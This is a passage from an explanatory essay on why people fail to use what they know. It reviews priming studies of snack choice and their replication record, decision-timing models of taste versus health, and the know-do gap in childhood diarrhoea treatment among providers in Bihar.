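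This is a serious problem for the claim that a prime gets people to use knowledge they would otherwise leave unused. Laran's words changed what people picked, but that does not show that the new choices fit their values better. A participant who was happy with her weight and wanted chocolate might have read "slim" and "diet" and taken an apple she did not want. Vosgerau and colleagues list his study among the 11% that tried to activate a particular goal, which does not show whether people value that goal above their others. The supermarket study is somewhat better evidence because the flyer worked on overweight customers, who are more likely to want to eat less, though some of them may not want to diet.

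Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking people about their goals. Vosgerau and colleagues describe an experiment by Kivetz and Zheng that did this with chocolate cake and fruit salad. The attempt to change people's self-control had no effect on those who did not think the cake would harm their long-term goals. Finding that primes also affect only people who hold the relevant value would be much better evidence that primes bring a stored value to mind.

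Expected regret is a less suitable test for unused knowledge, because it misses people who have forgotten. The host who bought the walnut cake without thinking of her friend did not expect to regret it. If she had, she would already have remembered the allergy. The test detects clear-eyed akrasia, in which people see that they are acting against their goals, but not retrieval failures. *Sweet lies* found no sign of a self-control conflict when weight-concerned women chose food. This could be because their weight mattered less to them than they said, or because it mattered a great deal but did not come to mind, since they would feel no conflict in either case.

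Vosgerau and colleagues also ran an experiment with real choices, which shows how hard it is to measure regret without changing the choice. They offered 93 students at a Korean university a choice between a pen worth about $1 and a cinema voucher worth about $9. The voucher was valid only on the Saturday before exam week for some students, and only on the Saturday after it for others. In an earlier survey of 40 students there, 36 said academic achievement mattered more to them than films, but 37 said they would enjoy a film that evening more than studying.

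Students expected to regret taking the voucher more if it was for the Saturday before exams (4.57 on a scale from 1 to 7) than if it was for the Saturday after (3.18). They were also less likely to take the earlier voucher (26 of 49 did) than the later one (36 of 44). Vosgerau and colleagues count those 26 students as self-control failures, although some of them may have thought they could see a film and still pass.

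Those 26 had not forgotten the exams. The offer came with a calendar that had exam week marked on it, and just before choosing, they had to say how much they would regret taking the voucher. The calendar or the question may have reminded some of the 23 who took the pen about the exams. To find out how many students would have forgotten, the researchers would have had to ask about their goals some days earlier, offer the voucher without mentioning exams, and ask about regret afterwards. Even then the answers might be unreliable, because people make excuses for what they have done, and on the Sunday before an exam students do not yet know how much seeing the film will affect their results.

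## Do the priming results hold up?

The snack experiments can only tell us about unused knowledge if their results are real, and psychologists have argued about results of this kind since the early 2010s. The argument covers three claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

- A prime makes related ideas quicker to recognise.
- A prime changes what people do.
- A prime changes what people do without their noticing its influence.

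### Quicker recognition

Researchers measured how accessible women's weight goals were with a lexical decision task, which relies on people recognizing a word faster after seeing a related one. Few psychologists dispute this effect, called *semantic priming*. It also occurs with food brands. *The Effect of Priming on Food Choice* (Farrar, Plagnol and Tapper, 2022) describes an experiment in which people saw a logo for 17 thousandths of a second and then responded faster to a related word than to an unrelated one. After the McDonald's logo, for example, they responded faster to "hamburger" than to "tires".

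Laran's sentences about dieting therefore probably made dieting come to mind more easily, but people may not have acted on those thoughts. In the study of 124 women, for instance, those whose weight goal came to mind more easily ate less only if they had high self-control.

### Two reviews that disagree

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies. In each study, researchers gave some people a prime and others a neutral task or no task, then measured a behavior, such as how much people ate or gave to charity. The primes included words like "win" and pictures of banknotes.

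The average effect was d = 0.37, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If people eat 200 calories of snacks on average, with a standard deviation of 100, a prime with this effect would change the average by 37 calories. With an effect of this size, the average person who got the prime would score higher than about 64% of those who did not.

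An earlier review, *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found almost the same average, about 0.35 over 352 effects of word primes. This is not independent support, because Dai and colleagues started from that review's data and added to it.

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews only *close replications*, which follow the original method as exactly as possible. In one well-known original study, people primed with the idea of a professor did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with soccer hooligans. The paper covers 70 close replications of 49 such findings, and their results depended almost entirely on who ran them.

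| | Studies in the 2023 review | Close replications with an original author | Close replications by independent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 351 | 18 | 52 |
| Average effect (d) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Significant in the expected direction | – | 12 | 0 |

Bad luck can't explain why all 52 independent replications failed. Half of the 70 replications had at least 126 participants. If the true effect were 0.37, a study of that size would detect it a little more than half the time, so independent teams should have had many successes.

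### How selective publication could produce both results

Suppose a prime has no effect, and 1,000 teams each test it on 63 people, the average sample size in the original studies that Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed. By chance, about 25 teams will get a statistically significant result in the direction they hoped for. In a study this small, a result is significant only if the effect size, d, is at least about 0.5, so those 25 results will average about 0.6. If journals publish all 25 but only 15 of the other 975, the 40 published results will average about 0.37. Replications that are published whatever they find will usually show an effect close to zero.

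In this example, researchers would have had to run almost 9,000 studies to fill the literature with 351, which is hard to believe. But they would need far fewer if they also measured several outcomes and reported the one that worked, or stopped collecting data as soon as the result became significant. Some of the 862 effects may also be real.

The same habits could explain why original authors succeeded where others failed. Eleven of their 12 successes came from studies without *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data and so have less freedom to choose a flattering analysis. The successful studies were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants, compared with 132 for the replications that failed. If the effects were real, large studies should have found them more often than small ones.

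Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. If the original authors got different results because they are better at running these experiments, the necessary skill would have to be very rare.

### Schimmack's criticisms

Dai and colleagues concluded that priming is real and robust, and that researchers could turn to asking how it works. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack gives 30 objections to this conclusion in *Priming* (2026), a post on his blog, Replication Index. The figures he quotes from the review are accurate, but some support his case better than others.

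His most damaging point is that the 13 effects from reports of preregistered studies averaged 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the rest. Only three of the 224 reports in the review described their studies as preregistered.

He also objects that Dai and colleagues give the average effect without saying what to expect from a new study. Their figures make it possible to work this out. The true effects in their analysis have a variance of about 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4, so 95% of them should lie between

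0.37 − 1.96 × 0.4 ≈ −0.4 and 0.37 + 1.96 × 0.4 ≈ 1.15

On these figures, nearly one in five primes would have a negative value, meaning an effect opposite to the one expected. A dietitian could not tell from the average whether the prime she wanted to use was one of them.

Dai and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for missing or exaggerated results, and the answer depends heavily on the method:

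| Assumption | Estimated effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Small studies exaggerate, first method (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Small studies exaggerate, second method (PET) | 0.15 |
| Researchers hide most results that are not significant | 0.27 |
| Researchers hide most results except significant ones in the expected direction | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues think the last assumption is less suitable than the one above it, because their data include both positive and negative effects. But a researcher who expects a prime to make people more generous has more reason to publish a significant increase than a significant decrease. However, the method behind the last two rows treats effects from the same study as independent. A newer method avoids this, and its estimate never fell below 0.14, even when Dai and colleagues assumed that significant results were 10,000 times as likely to be published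 as others. Their data therefore contain some sign of an effect that missing studies alone do not explain, although flexible analysis could have produced it.

Schimmack misreads one of these numbers in an earlier post, *Priming MAY Work* (2026). He says the PET method would have put the average effect close to zero under a stricter test of significance, and he cites 0.025. But 0.025 is the lower bound of the confidence interval, and the estimate is 0.15.

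His argument is also weaker when he lists dropping participants and using control variables as warning signs. Researchers reported dropping participants in 41 of the 224 reports and using control variables in 70, but Dai and colleagues did not find significantly larger effects in those studies. His objection about sample size is stronger. If the true effect is 0.37, a study of 63 people will detect it only about three times in ten, so if nearly every experiment in a set of small studies finds an effect, something must have gone unreported.

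### The defenders' replies

Dai and colleagues reply that 13 preregistered effects are too few to settle anything. The confidence interval for those effects runs from −0.20 to 0.24, so a small benefit is still possible. But an average of 0.37 is well above that range, and the preregistered result is consistent with what independent teams found in much larger numbers.

They also suggest that replications may fail because of differences in place, period, participants or method. For example, a word that makes people think of dieting in one country may not do so in another. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that some hidden condition would have had to cancel the effect in all 52 independent replications. The results of these replications also did not differ from one another by more than chance, as they should have if priming worked in some settings and not in others.

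A better reply is that the 35 findings the independent teams tested were not a random sample. The teams may have chosen findings they already doubted, and other primes might do better. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this possibility but think it is now up to supporters of priming to produce a successful independent replication.

The defence of priming most relevant to unused knowledge is that its effects depend on what people value, as we would expect if primes bring stored values to mind. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when people valued the goal or behaviour more. In the 2023 review, primes directly connected with a behaviour had an average effect of 0.38 in ordinary conditions and −0.45 when people valued the goal less.

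This is weaker support than it looks, because at most eight of the 862 effects came from people who had been made to value the goal less. Making people value the goal more than usual hardly changed the effect, which was then 0.40. Not valuing the goal also wouldn't explain a reversal. A prime about winning should do nothing for someone who does not care about winning, but there is no obvious reason it should make them try less hard.

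### Influence that people do not notice

Most of the studies Dai and colleagues reviewed were not designed to show that primes work without people noticing. About 84% of the effects came from primes that people could consciously see. Only 38% came from studies that used a *funnelled debriefing*, in which the experimenter asks increasingly specific questions to find out whether participants guessed the study's purpose.

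In the review, priming effects were about the same size whether or not people could notice the prime. The average effect was 0.41 for primes too brief or faint to see and 0.36 for visible ones, and it was almost the same in studies with and without a funnelled debriefing. If the effects are real, this suggests that they do not depend on people guessing what the experimenter wants. But these averages come from the same doubtful literature as the review's other results, so the evidence that primes influence people without their noticing is no stronger than the evidence that primes influence people at all.

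Whether people notice a prime matters less for unused knowledge than for other debates about priming. A large sign about nut allergies would have helped the host as much as a word she barely saw. But when a prime is visible, people may change their behaviour to please the experimenter, not because they remembered something they care about.

### Primes and food

Eating might be a better case for priming than trivia tests, because many people already want to eat healthily and often fail to. Buckland and colleagues reviewed experiments on weight-control cues in 2018. In *Affective and reflective attitudes toward vegetarian food consumption*, Daiss and Jansen (2025) say that such a review found small but reliable effects. An average of published experiments can hide failures, though, so it helps to look at individual studies.

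Forwood, Ahern and colleagues (2015), in *Priming healthy eating*, tested whether a promising result would hold for a wider population. They showed people adverts in which someone enjoyed a banana, orange juice or vegetable soup, then asked them to choose between a fruit and a sweet snack in each of seven pairs. In the first study, of 143 volunteers, hungry people chose less fruit than others, but the adverts partly offset this. Among people who were at least slightly hungry, the odds of choosing fruit were 2.3 times as high with the adverts as without them.

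In the second study, with a representative sample of 764 people, this effect did not appear overall. It appeared only among more educated people who were hungry, whose odds were 1.4 times as high. Less educated people chose the same with or without the adverts. All the choices were hypothetical. The comparison group saw no adverts, so some people may have guessed that the researchers were interested in fruit.

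Forwood and colleagues also list eight earlier studies of food cues, and five of these found an effect only among people who were overweight or restricting what they ate. This fits the idea that a cue works by reminding people of a goal they already have. Chance could also explain it, because researchers who look at several groups will often find one in which a useless cue seems to work. If they test a useless cue in five separate groups at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

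*The role of attention and health goals in nudging healthy food choice* (Gillebaart, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent experiment in a Dutch supermarket. The researchers gave 95 shoppers a basket each and asked them to pick a snack costing up to €2.50. Some baskets had pictures of a banana, peanuts and tomatoes in the bottom, while others had pictures of lemon juice, baking powder and tomato paste. The researchers used a European nutrition label to score each snack from 1 to 5, where 5 is the healthiest.

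On average, the pictures of healthy food made no detectable difference (2.66, compared with 2.53 for the other pictures). They did seem to help shoppers who said healthy eating was very important to them, who chose snacks almost one point healthier. Shoppers who cared less chose snacks nearly one point less healthy with the pictures of healthy food, but this difference could have been due to chance.

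One would expect this pattern if the pictures reminded people of a stored value, but the evidence for it is weak. The study had few participants, and in a further analysis of 81 of them, neither group's change was significant by itself. Gillebaart and colleagues asked about healthy eating only after people had chosen their snacks, so the choice may have affected the answer. They also overstate the contrast between the groups by describing the second as having weak or non-existent goals. Participants rated the importance of healthy eating at 5.8 out of 7 on average, and the calculation for people with a "low" goal used a rating of about 4.7, which is still above the middle of the scale.

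Daiss and Jansen used a much more explicit prime. They gave 128 sports students in Germany a text of about 350 words, either on the environmental harm of meat production or on identity fraud. The students then rated pictures of food, did a test of automatic associations and picked 20 products from an online supermarket. Those who read about meat had more favourable attitudes to vegetarian food, but they did not choose significantly fewer meat products (an average of 1.55, compared with 1.94 in the other group).

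Even the change in attitudes is uncertain. The two groups differed in their proportions of men and women, and women liked vegetarian food more whichever text they read. When Daiss and Jansen adjusted for this, the differences in attitudes were no longer significant, and both groups chose an average of 1.74 meat products. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about stored knowledge, because the text included reasons to avoid meat and five tips for doing so, some of which may have been new to the students.

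### How much weight can the snack studies bear?

There appears to be no published close replication of Laran's experiments on choices for now and later, or of the experiments in which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had people recall past temptations. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, which searches a register of attempts to repeat more than 4,400 findings, is a good place to check for new ones. Until one is published, the best guide is how well similar findings have replicated.

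By that standard, Laran's results deserve the least confidence. He primed people by having them unscramble sentences, the method used in a famous 1996 experiment in which words about old age seemed to make people walk more slowly. Other researchers later failed to repeat that result. Laran's main finding is also an *interaction*, meaning the prime had different effects on choices for now and for later. Interactions are harder to detect because chance affects both of the differences that the researcher compares. If each person makes only one choice, it takes about four times as many people to detect a difference between two effects as to detect a single effect of the same size.

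The failed replications count less against the work on past temptations. People who recall turning down a cake are aware of that memory, so the result does not depend on a few words influencing them without their noticing. But the result is also an interaction, between the memory and how impulsive people are, and it still needs an independent test. We can probably be more confident that recalling such episodes can affect what people eat than that it helps one kind of person and harms another.

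The recipe flyer study by Papies and colleagues has the advantage of measuring real purchases, and the Dutch basket study gives some support to the idea that a cue works only for people with the right goal. But neither study makes a 75% drop in snack purchases believable. If the flyer has any effect, it is probably much smaller.

A fair test of whether primes make people use values they already hold would need far more people than most of these studies had. Researchers would have to ask about people's goals some days beforehand, preregister the analysis and let each person choose for only one date. They would need about 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and over 3,000 for the same chance of detecting that the effect is larger by 0.2 in people who hold the goal than in people who do not.

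## What happens to knowledge while a choice is being made?

The priming experiments recorded which snack people picked, but not how they decided. Most people choose between chocolate and fruit within a second or two. In that time, their knowledge that fruit is healthier could affect the choice from the start, only later, or not at all. Psychologists have built models of this brief period that researchers have used to study why people who know and care about health often choose as if they didn't.

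### A choice as a build-up of evidence

In these models, the best known of which is the *drift-diffusion model*, a person choosing between two options gathers evidence until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. "Evidence" means anything that counts for or against an option, such as chocolate tasting better. Each feature pushes the balance at a steady rate, which depends on how much the person cares about the feature and how much the options differ in it. Random noise also moves the balance, so someone may choose differently between the same two snacks on different days.

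A feature has no effect until the person begins to process it, so timing matters. Suppose there is no noise, the balance starts at zero, and the threshold is 0.5 in either direction. Taste pushes towards chocolate at 1 unit per second, starting 0.3 seconds after the person sees the snacks. Health pushes towards fruit at 2 units per second.

If health enters at 0.9 seconds, the person has already chosen chocolate at 0.8 seconds, because taste reaches the threshold half a second after it enters. If health enters at 0.5 seconds, taste has moved the balance only 0.2 units towards chocolate. The balance then moves towards fruit at 2 − 1 = 1 unit per second and has 0.7 units to cover, so the person chooses fruit at 1.2 seconds. Health has twice the weight of taste in both cases.

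| Health enters | Threshold | Balance when health enters | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 0.5 | Choice already made | Chocolate at 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 | 0.2 towards chocolate | Fruit at 1.2 s |
| 0.9 s | 1 | 0.6 towards chocolate | Fruit at 2.5 s |

The last row describes a more cautious person, who waits for twice as much evidence and so chooses fruit even though health enters late.

A person can also choose the chocolate because health has little weight for them. If health pushed at only half a unit per second, chocolate would win however early health entered. This choice is not necessarily a failure, since the person may simply care more about taste. The person who takes chocolate at 0.8 seconds, however, has chosen against the feature that matters more to them.

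### Following the mouse

*Dietary self-control is related to the speed with which attributes of healthfulness* (Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2015) estimated when tastiness and healthiness each begin to affect a choice between foods. The 28 students in the study fasted for four hours, rated 160 foods for tastiness and healthiness, and read a short web article on the importance of healthy eating. They then made 280 choices between two foods, most of them by moving a computer mouse. The foods appeared in the top corners of the screen only after the mouse had started to move, which encouraged students to decide while moving it. At the end, they received one of the foods they had chosen.

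If the mouse heads towards a chocolate bar and then bends towards an apple, the bend suggests when health began to matter. Sullivan and colleagues divided each movement into 101 equal slices of time and measured how much its direction in each slice depended on the difference in tastiness and on the difference in healthiness. Across the group, tastiness began to have a lasting effect at slice 55 and healthiness at slice 67. They estimated the delay at about 195 milliseconds from an analysis of individual students. For 32% of the students, healthiness never had a detectable lasting effect, although they had rated every food for it earlier in the session.

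When one food was tastier and the other healthier, students chose the healthier one 25% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 2% to 78%. Among the half who chose it more often, tastiness began to count at slice 60 and healthiness at slice 67. Among the other half, tastiness began to count at slice 56 and healthiness not until slice 85. Differences in this timing accounted for up to 39% of the variation in how often students chose the healthier food.

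### Does health really start later?

A weak influence takes longer to detect than a strong one, even if both begin at the same moment. If the students cared less about health than about taste, the effect of health on their mouse movements would have taken longer to stand out from the noise. Health would then seem to start influencing them late if they gave it little weight, and those students would also choose fruit least often.

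To check for this problem, Sullivan and colleagues worked out when each feature reached a given percentage of its own final strength, then traced the curve back to its beginning. Timing then accounted for only 13% of the variation in self-control, and the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Their comparison of individual start times was significant (p = 0.032) only because the test looked for a difference in one direction. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about p = 0.064.

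Sullivan and Huettel (2021), in *Healthful choices depend on the latency and rate of information accumulation*, estimated how much weight people gave to taste and health separately from when each began to affect the choice. They fitted a build-up model to the choices and response times of 79 adults, who each made 300 choices between foods. On average, taste began to affect the choice after 409 milliseconds and health after 866. The model predicted behaviour better with separate start times than with a shared one. Weights alone explained 57% of the variation in how often people chose the healthier food, and adding timing raised this to 72%.

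Taste also had about 3.6 times the weight of health. With these average values, a person would choose a food that was one point tastier over one that was one point healthier, even if health entered first. The late entry of health can therefore explain only some of the unhealthy choices, mainly those where one food was much healthier than the other and only slightly less tasty.

Other researchers have found the same order. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* found that taste began to influence mouse movements at 899 milliseconds and health at 1,044. *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability* also reports that people considered taste before health when they chose naturally. But these start times are inferred from behaviour, and recordings of brain activity match them less well. *Alpha oscillations and event-related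 potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction* used a build-up model to predict when signals for taste and health should appear in the brain. No signal for healthiness followed the predicted course, but when people were trying to focus on health, one did appear after 200 to 400 milliseconds, which would be early enough to affect most choices.

More recordings are now available to test this. *An Open Dataset of Human Electroencephalographic and Behavioural Responses to Food Images* (Chae, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2026) contains the brain activity of 117 people who looked at each food for two seconds before learning whether to judge its healthiness, its tastiness or whether they would like to eat it. Because participants could not prepare an answer during those two seconds, researchers can look for the first sign of each feature in the recordings without relying on hand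 movements.

The best evidence that timing matters comes from choices about money. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and saw the amounts and the dates at slightly different moments. They were more patient when they saw the amounts first than when they saw the dates first. The offers were the same, so the order must have made the difference. Nobody appears to have shown the same thing for taste and health, which are harder to separate because a picture of a cake conveys both at once.

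### Directing attention to health

If people consider health late or give it little weight, drawing their attention to it should change what they choose. Todd Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Antonio Rangel tested this in a 2011 brain-scanning experiment, described in Caltech's *Think Healthy, Eat Healthy*. They showed 180 foods, one at a time, to 33 hungry adults who were not dieting, and gave them up to three seconds to decide whether they wanted to eat each one afterwards. Before every ten foods, an instruction told them to consider healthiness, consider tastiness or decide naturally. The researchers stressed that they should always choose what they preferred.

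People agreed to eat 50% of the foods when they decided naturally and 34% when they considered healthiness. When considering healthiness, they turned down more of the foods they rated as unhealthy, including tasty ones, and accepted more of those they rated as healthy but not tasty. The instruction to consider tastiness made no real difference, probably because people already did so. Activity in a part of the brain that tracks how much a person wants a food also followed healthiness more closely after the health instruction. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* used the same kind of instruction and found that a focus on health made healthiness count for more and tastiness for less.

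The instruction was a reminder because it openly told people what to consider, and it gave no facts about any food. But these people were not trying to lose weight, so the experiment can't show that they chose better by their own standards when they thought about health.

In *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices*, Köster, Buabang and colleagues (2023) used a less direct method and also controlled how long people had to decide. Their second study had 318 people in Britain, who all said they valued a healthy diet but sometimes enjoyed unhealthy food. Before each set of 12 choices, some people rated six foods for healthiness, some rated them for tastiness, and a control group rated them for both. Each choice was between a healthy food and a tasty one. In some sets people had to answer within one second, and in others they had to wait two seconds and then answer within the next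 second.

| Group or condition | Healthy choices |
|---|---|
| Rated healthiness | 27% |
| Rated both (control) | 16% |
| Rated tastiness | 15% |
| Answered within one second | 22% |
| Answered after two to three seconds | 17% |

The health ratings worked as a prime. This result is more trustworthy than most of the earlier priming results because Köster and colleagues preregistered the study and found the same effect in their first study, which had 161 participants. However, people who had just rated six foods for healthiness may have guessed what interested the researchers.

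Contrary to the model's prediction, the prime helped about as much in quick choices as in slow ones. If the prime worked by making people consider health first, it should have helped most in quick choices, when taste had less time to affect the decision. Earlier evidence is mixed. In a re-analysis of the 2011 experiment, the instruction to consider health had its largest effect on fast decisions, but Sullivan and Huettel found that reading about the importance of health lowered the weight of taste without reliably changing when taste or health began to affect the choice.

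People chose healthy food more often when they had less time, which is also surprising. Sullivan and Huettel had found that longer decisions tended to be healthier, and they recommended making people wait before they choose. But their participants set their own pace, and people may take longer when they are seriously considering health. Köster and colleagues set the time themselves, which is a better test of what a delay does. They suggest that haste makes people less accurate, which could easily explain the difference. If people choose healthy food 17% of the time when they think properly, but 15% of their hurried choices are no better than coin flips, they will choose healthy food in 0.85 × 17% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 22%, of their hurried choices. In that case hurried people were not thinking more about health, and a compulsory wait would not make their choices healthier.

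Kruse, Korb and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices*, compared a prime with a reminder in two experiments of about 40 people each. The prime was a video of three or four minutes, on either balanced diets or headaches, shown before each half of the task. The reminder was a symbol or coloured frame, shown at every choice, that signalled whether to focus on short-term or long-term consequences. Participants chose the healthier food 66% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second when focusing on the long term, compared with 24% and 30% when focusing on the short term. The diet video had no overall effect in either experiment. In the first, it slightly raised healthy choices when people were also focusing on the long term (68%, compared with 64% after the headache video), but the second did not confirm this.

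The mouse movements changed as well. When people focused on the short term, taste influenced most of the movement more than health did. When they focused on the long term, the two had about equal influence.

The reminder clearly had a larger effect than the video, but not necessarily because it was explicit. It appeared at every choice, while participants saw the diet video once and then made 120 choices. Some may also have taken "focus on the long-term consequences" as a request to pick the healthier food. Nobody chose without an instruction, so the gap of 34 to 41 points could come partly from the short-term focus making choices less healthy than usual.

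### Mental load, hunger and craving

People often choose while they are thinking about something else. In *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999), Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin had students memorise a number and walk to another room, choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way. When the real foods were in front of them, about 60% of those with a seven-digit number chose the cake, compared with about 40% of those with a two-digit number. The length of the number made little difference when they saw only photographs. Shiv and Fedorikhin argue that the desire for cake arises quickly and without effort, while thinking about the consequences takes mental capacity that the longer number was using.

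Careless choosing can't explain this result, because random choices would have moved the figure from 40% towards 50% but not beyond it. It might still explain the effect of hurry. Frederick Zimmerman and Sandhya Shimoga found in 2014 that food adverts led people to choose more unhealthy snacks if they were holding a long number in mind, but had no clear effect on people holding a short one. This supports a role for mental load, although the study was not a close replication of the cake experiment. The results on time pressure suggest that making thinking harder doesn't always lead more people to choose cake.

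Hunger and craving could also affect the choice by making the food more tempting. In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein grouped them with thirst, pain and sexual desire as *visceral* states. He argued that a strong enough visceral state narrows a person's attention to whatever would satisfy it and crowds out almost every other goal. People may then knowingly act against their own interests. Afterwards they remember the state only faintly, so they underestimate what it will make them do next time.

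Suppose that hunger triples the push from taste in the worked example, to 3 units per second. The person then chooses chocolate after about 0.47 seconds, just before health would have started to affect the choice at 0.5 seconds. Even if health had started to affect the choice earlier, the person would not reliably choose the fruit, because taste now pushes harder than health. Hunger, unlike a delay, can therefore outweigh knowledge that the person is fully using.

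Later studies partly support Loewenstein's account. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Their current hunger affected their choices even if they were to get the snack just after lunch, when they would probably be full. In that group, 42% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had recently eaten. Hungry people also chose less fruit in the first study by Forwood and colleagues, but hunger did not predict food choices in the first study by Köster and colleagues. Everyone in the Köster study had been told not to eat for two hours beforehand, so there may have been too few well-fed people to show a difference. Ordinary hunger before a snack is also much milder than the cravings that Loewenstein used to explain addiction.

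### Too late, too little or not at all?

Most of these choices look more like weighting failures than retrieval failures, if they are failures at all. The participants could say which foods were healthier, and many had thought about health minutes earlier. The control group in Köster and colleagues' second study rated foods for healthiness before every set of choices, and still chose the tasty food 84% of the time. Their knowledge about health was probably available to them but had little influence on their choices. Many may have been content with that, since participants in that study rated the importance of taste at 8.8 out of 10 and health at 6.2. Someone with those priorities who takes the chocolate has usually not failed to use what they know.

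Someone can be able to recall a fact without thinking of it at a particular moment, though, and these data can't always show whether they thought of it. In a build-up model, health "enters" when it begins to affect the choice, which could also be when it comes to mind. Suppose a person chooses chocolate at 0.8 seconds, and health would have entered at 0.9. If they think of health as they reach for the wrapper, this is a weighting failure, because the thought came too late to count. If they never think of it because they have already chosen, this is a retrieval failure. The choice and the response time are the same in both cases. A late bend in the path of the mouse would show that health had come to mind, but a straight path fits both a person who never thought of it and a person who thought of it and gave it no weight. The 32% of students whose movements showed no lasting effect of health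 could have been either.

A prime that changes people's choices may remind them of something they know or make them give it more weight, and the change in choices alone does not show which. Suppose that health decides the choice whenever people think of it, and that they think of it in 16% of choices without the prime and 27% with it. The results would then match those of Köster and colleagues exactly, and the prime would have worked by reminding people of health more often. The results would be the same if people thought of health every time and the prime made it count for more. Köster and colleagues leave open whether their prime made health more noticeable, more valued or both. The estimates in Sullivan and Huettel favour a change in weight, but they are too imprecise to rule out a change in when health enters the decision. Health entered about 150 milliseconds earlier for people who had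 read about its importance than for people who had read about taste, with a confidence interval from 424 milliseconds earlier to 122 later.

Researchers might be able to tell whether people sometimes forget about health or always consider it but give it little weight by looking at single choices instead of averages. If people sometimes forget, their mouse movements should fall into two groups, one with a clear pull towards the healthier food and one with none. If they always consider health but give it little weight, nearly every movement should show a slight pull.

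When knowledge enters a choice a fraction of a second late, the delay matters only if the person decides quickly. A host who spends five minutes in a bakery has ample time to take her friend's allergy into account, unless she settles on the walnut cake in the first second.

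## Why do doctors give worse care than they know how to give?

Medicine offers a clearer test of whether people use what they know than a choice between chocolate and fruit, because someone who picks chocolate may not be going against anything they value. In medicine, there are guidelines on which treatment is right, so researchers can find out whether a provider knows them and then see what the provider does.

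Researchers measure this difference by testing the same provider twice. In a *vignette*, an interviewer describes an imaginary patient, answers the provider's questions and records the treatment the provider recommends. On another day, an actor (a *standardised patient*) arrives unannounced and pretends to have the same illness. The *know-do gap* is the difference between what providers recommend in the vignette and what they do for the actor. In *Study finds cause of puzzling low use of diarrhoea cure* (2024), the public policy professor Jishnu Das traces the finding of this gap to two 2007 papers from India and Tanzania.

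The gap between what providers know and what they do can be very large. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes a study in India and China that compared providers' choices in a vignette with their choices when an actor presented the same case. The patient has had a cough and fever for two to three weeks, so providers should suspect tuberculosis and order a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or refer the patient. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, the share of providers who chose these tests was higher in the vignette than with the actor, by 62 percentage points in Delhi and 47 in China.

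### Diarrhoea and pneumonia in Bihar

Diarrhoea kills about 500,000 children under five each year, mostly through dehydration. Oral rehydration salts (ORS), which parents mix with water, would prevent most of these deaths, and a course costs about 15 US cents, according to Global Health NOW's *Child Diarrhea Has a Cheap and Easy Fix* (2024).

Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, studied 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar. About 80% had no medical degree, but they were the people local parents consulted. All 340 answered a vignette about a father whose two-year-old son has had loose stools for two days. An actor playing the father also visited 178 of them, chosen at random. An actor playing the parent of a child with pneumonia visited the other 162.

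| Diarrhoea case | In the vignette | With the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Gave ORS, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Gave potentially harmful drugs and no ORS | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Gave fully correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |
| Asked how often the child passed stools | 46.2% | 29.8% |

The practitioners' knowledge of the treatment had gaps. In the vignette, 65% said they would give antibiotics along with ORS, although a child with these symptoms does not need antibiotics. Some may not have recognised the drugs they were choosing, since 36 people prescribed an antibiotic and then said they had not. But most knew that the child should have ORS, and fewer than one in five gave it to the actor. The visits were short, at 1.6 minutes on average, but that was long enough to think of a treatment most of them could name.

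Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small. In the vignette, 11.8% of practitioners prescribed drugs but no antibiotic, compared with 14.8% with the actor. These figures leave out practitioners who gave no treatment, who made up 4.7% in the vignette and 21% with the actor. If we include them, the share who gave antibiotics fell from 84% in the vignette to 64% with the actor. That may not have been worse care, because the case was severe enough for hospital and the researchers had no record of who referred the child there.

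Even so, the gap was much larger for diarrhoea. One likely reason is that practitioners in the area prescribe antibiotics for almost everything. The guidelines recommend antibiotics for pneumonia, so practitioners can give the right drug out of habit, without using what they know about the disease.

### What would make a provider give ORS?

In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations for the gap: providers might think parents want something else, they might earn more from other drugs, or they might have run out of ORS. The experiment covered 2,282 private providers in 253 towns in Bihar and the richer state of Karnataka. The providers included doctors, practitioners of traditional medicine, untrained practitioners and pharmacists.

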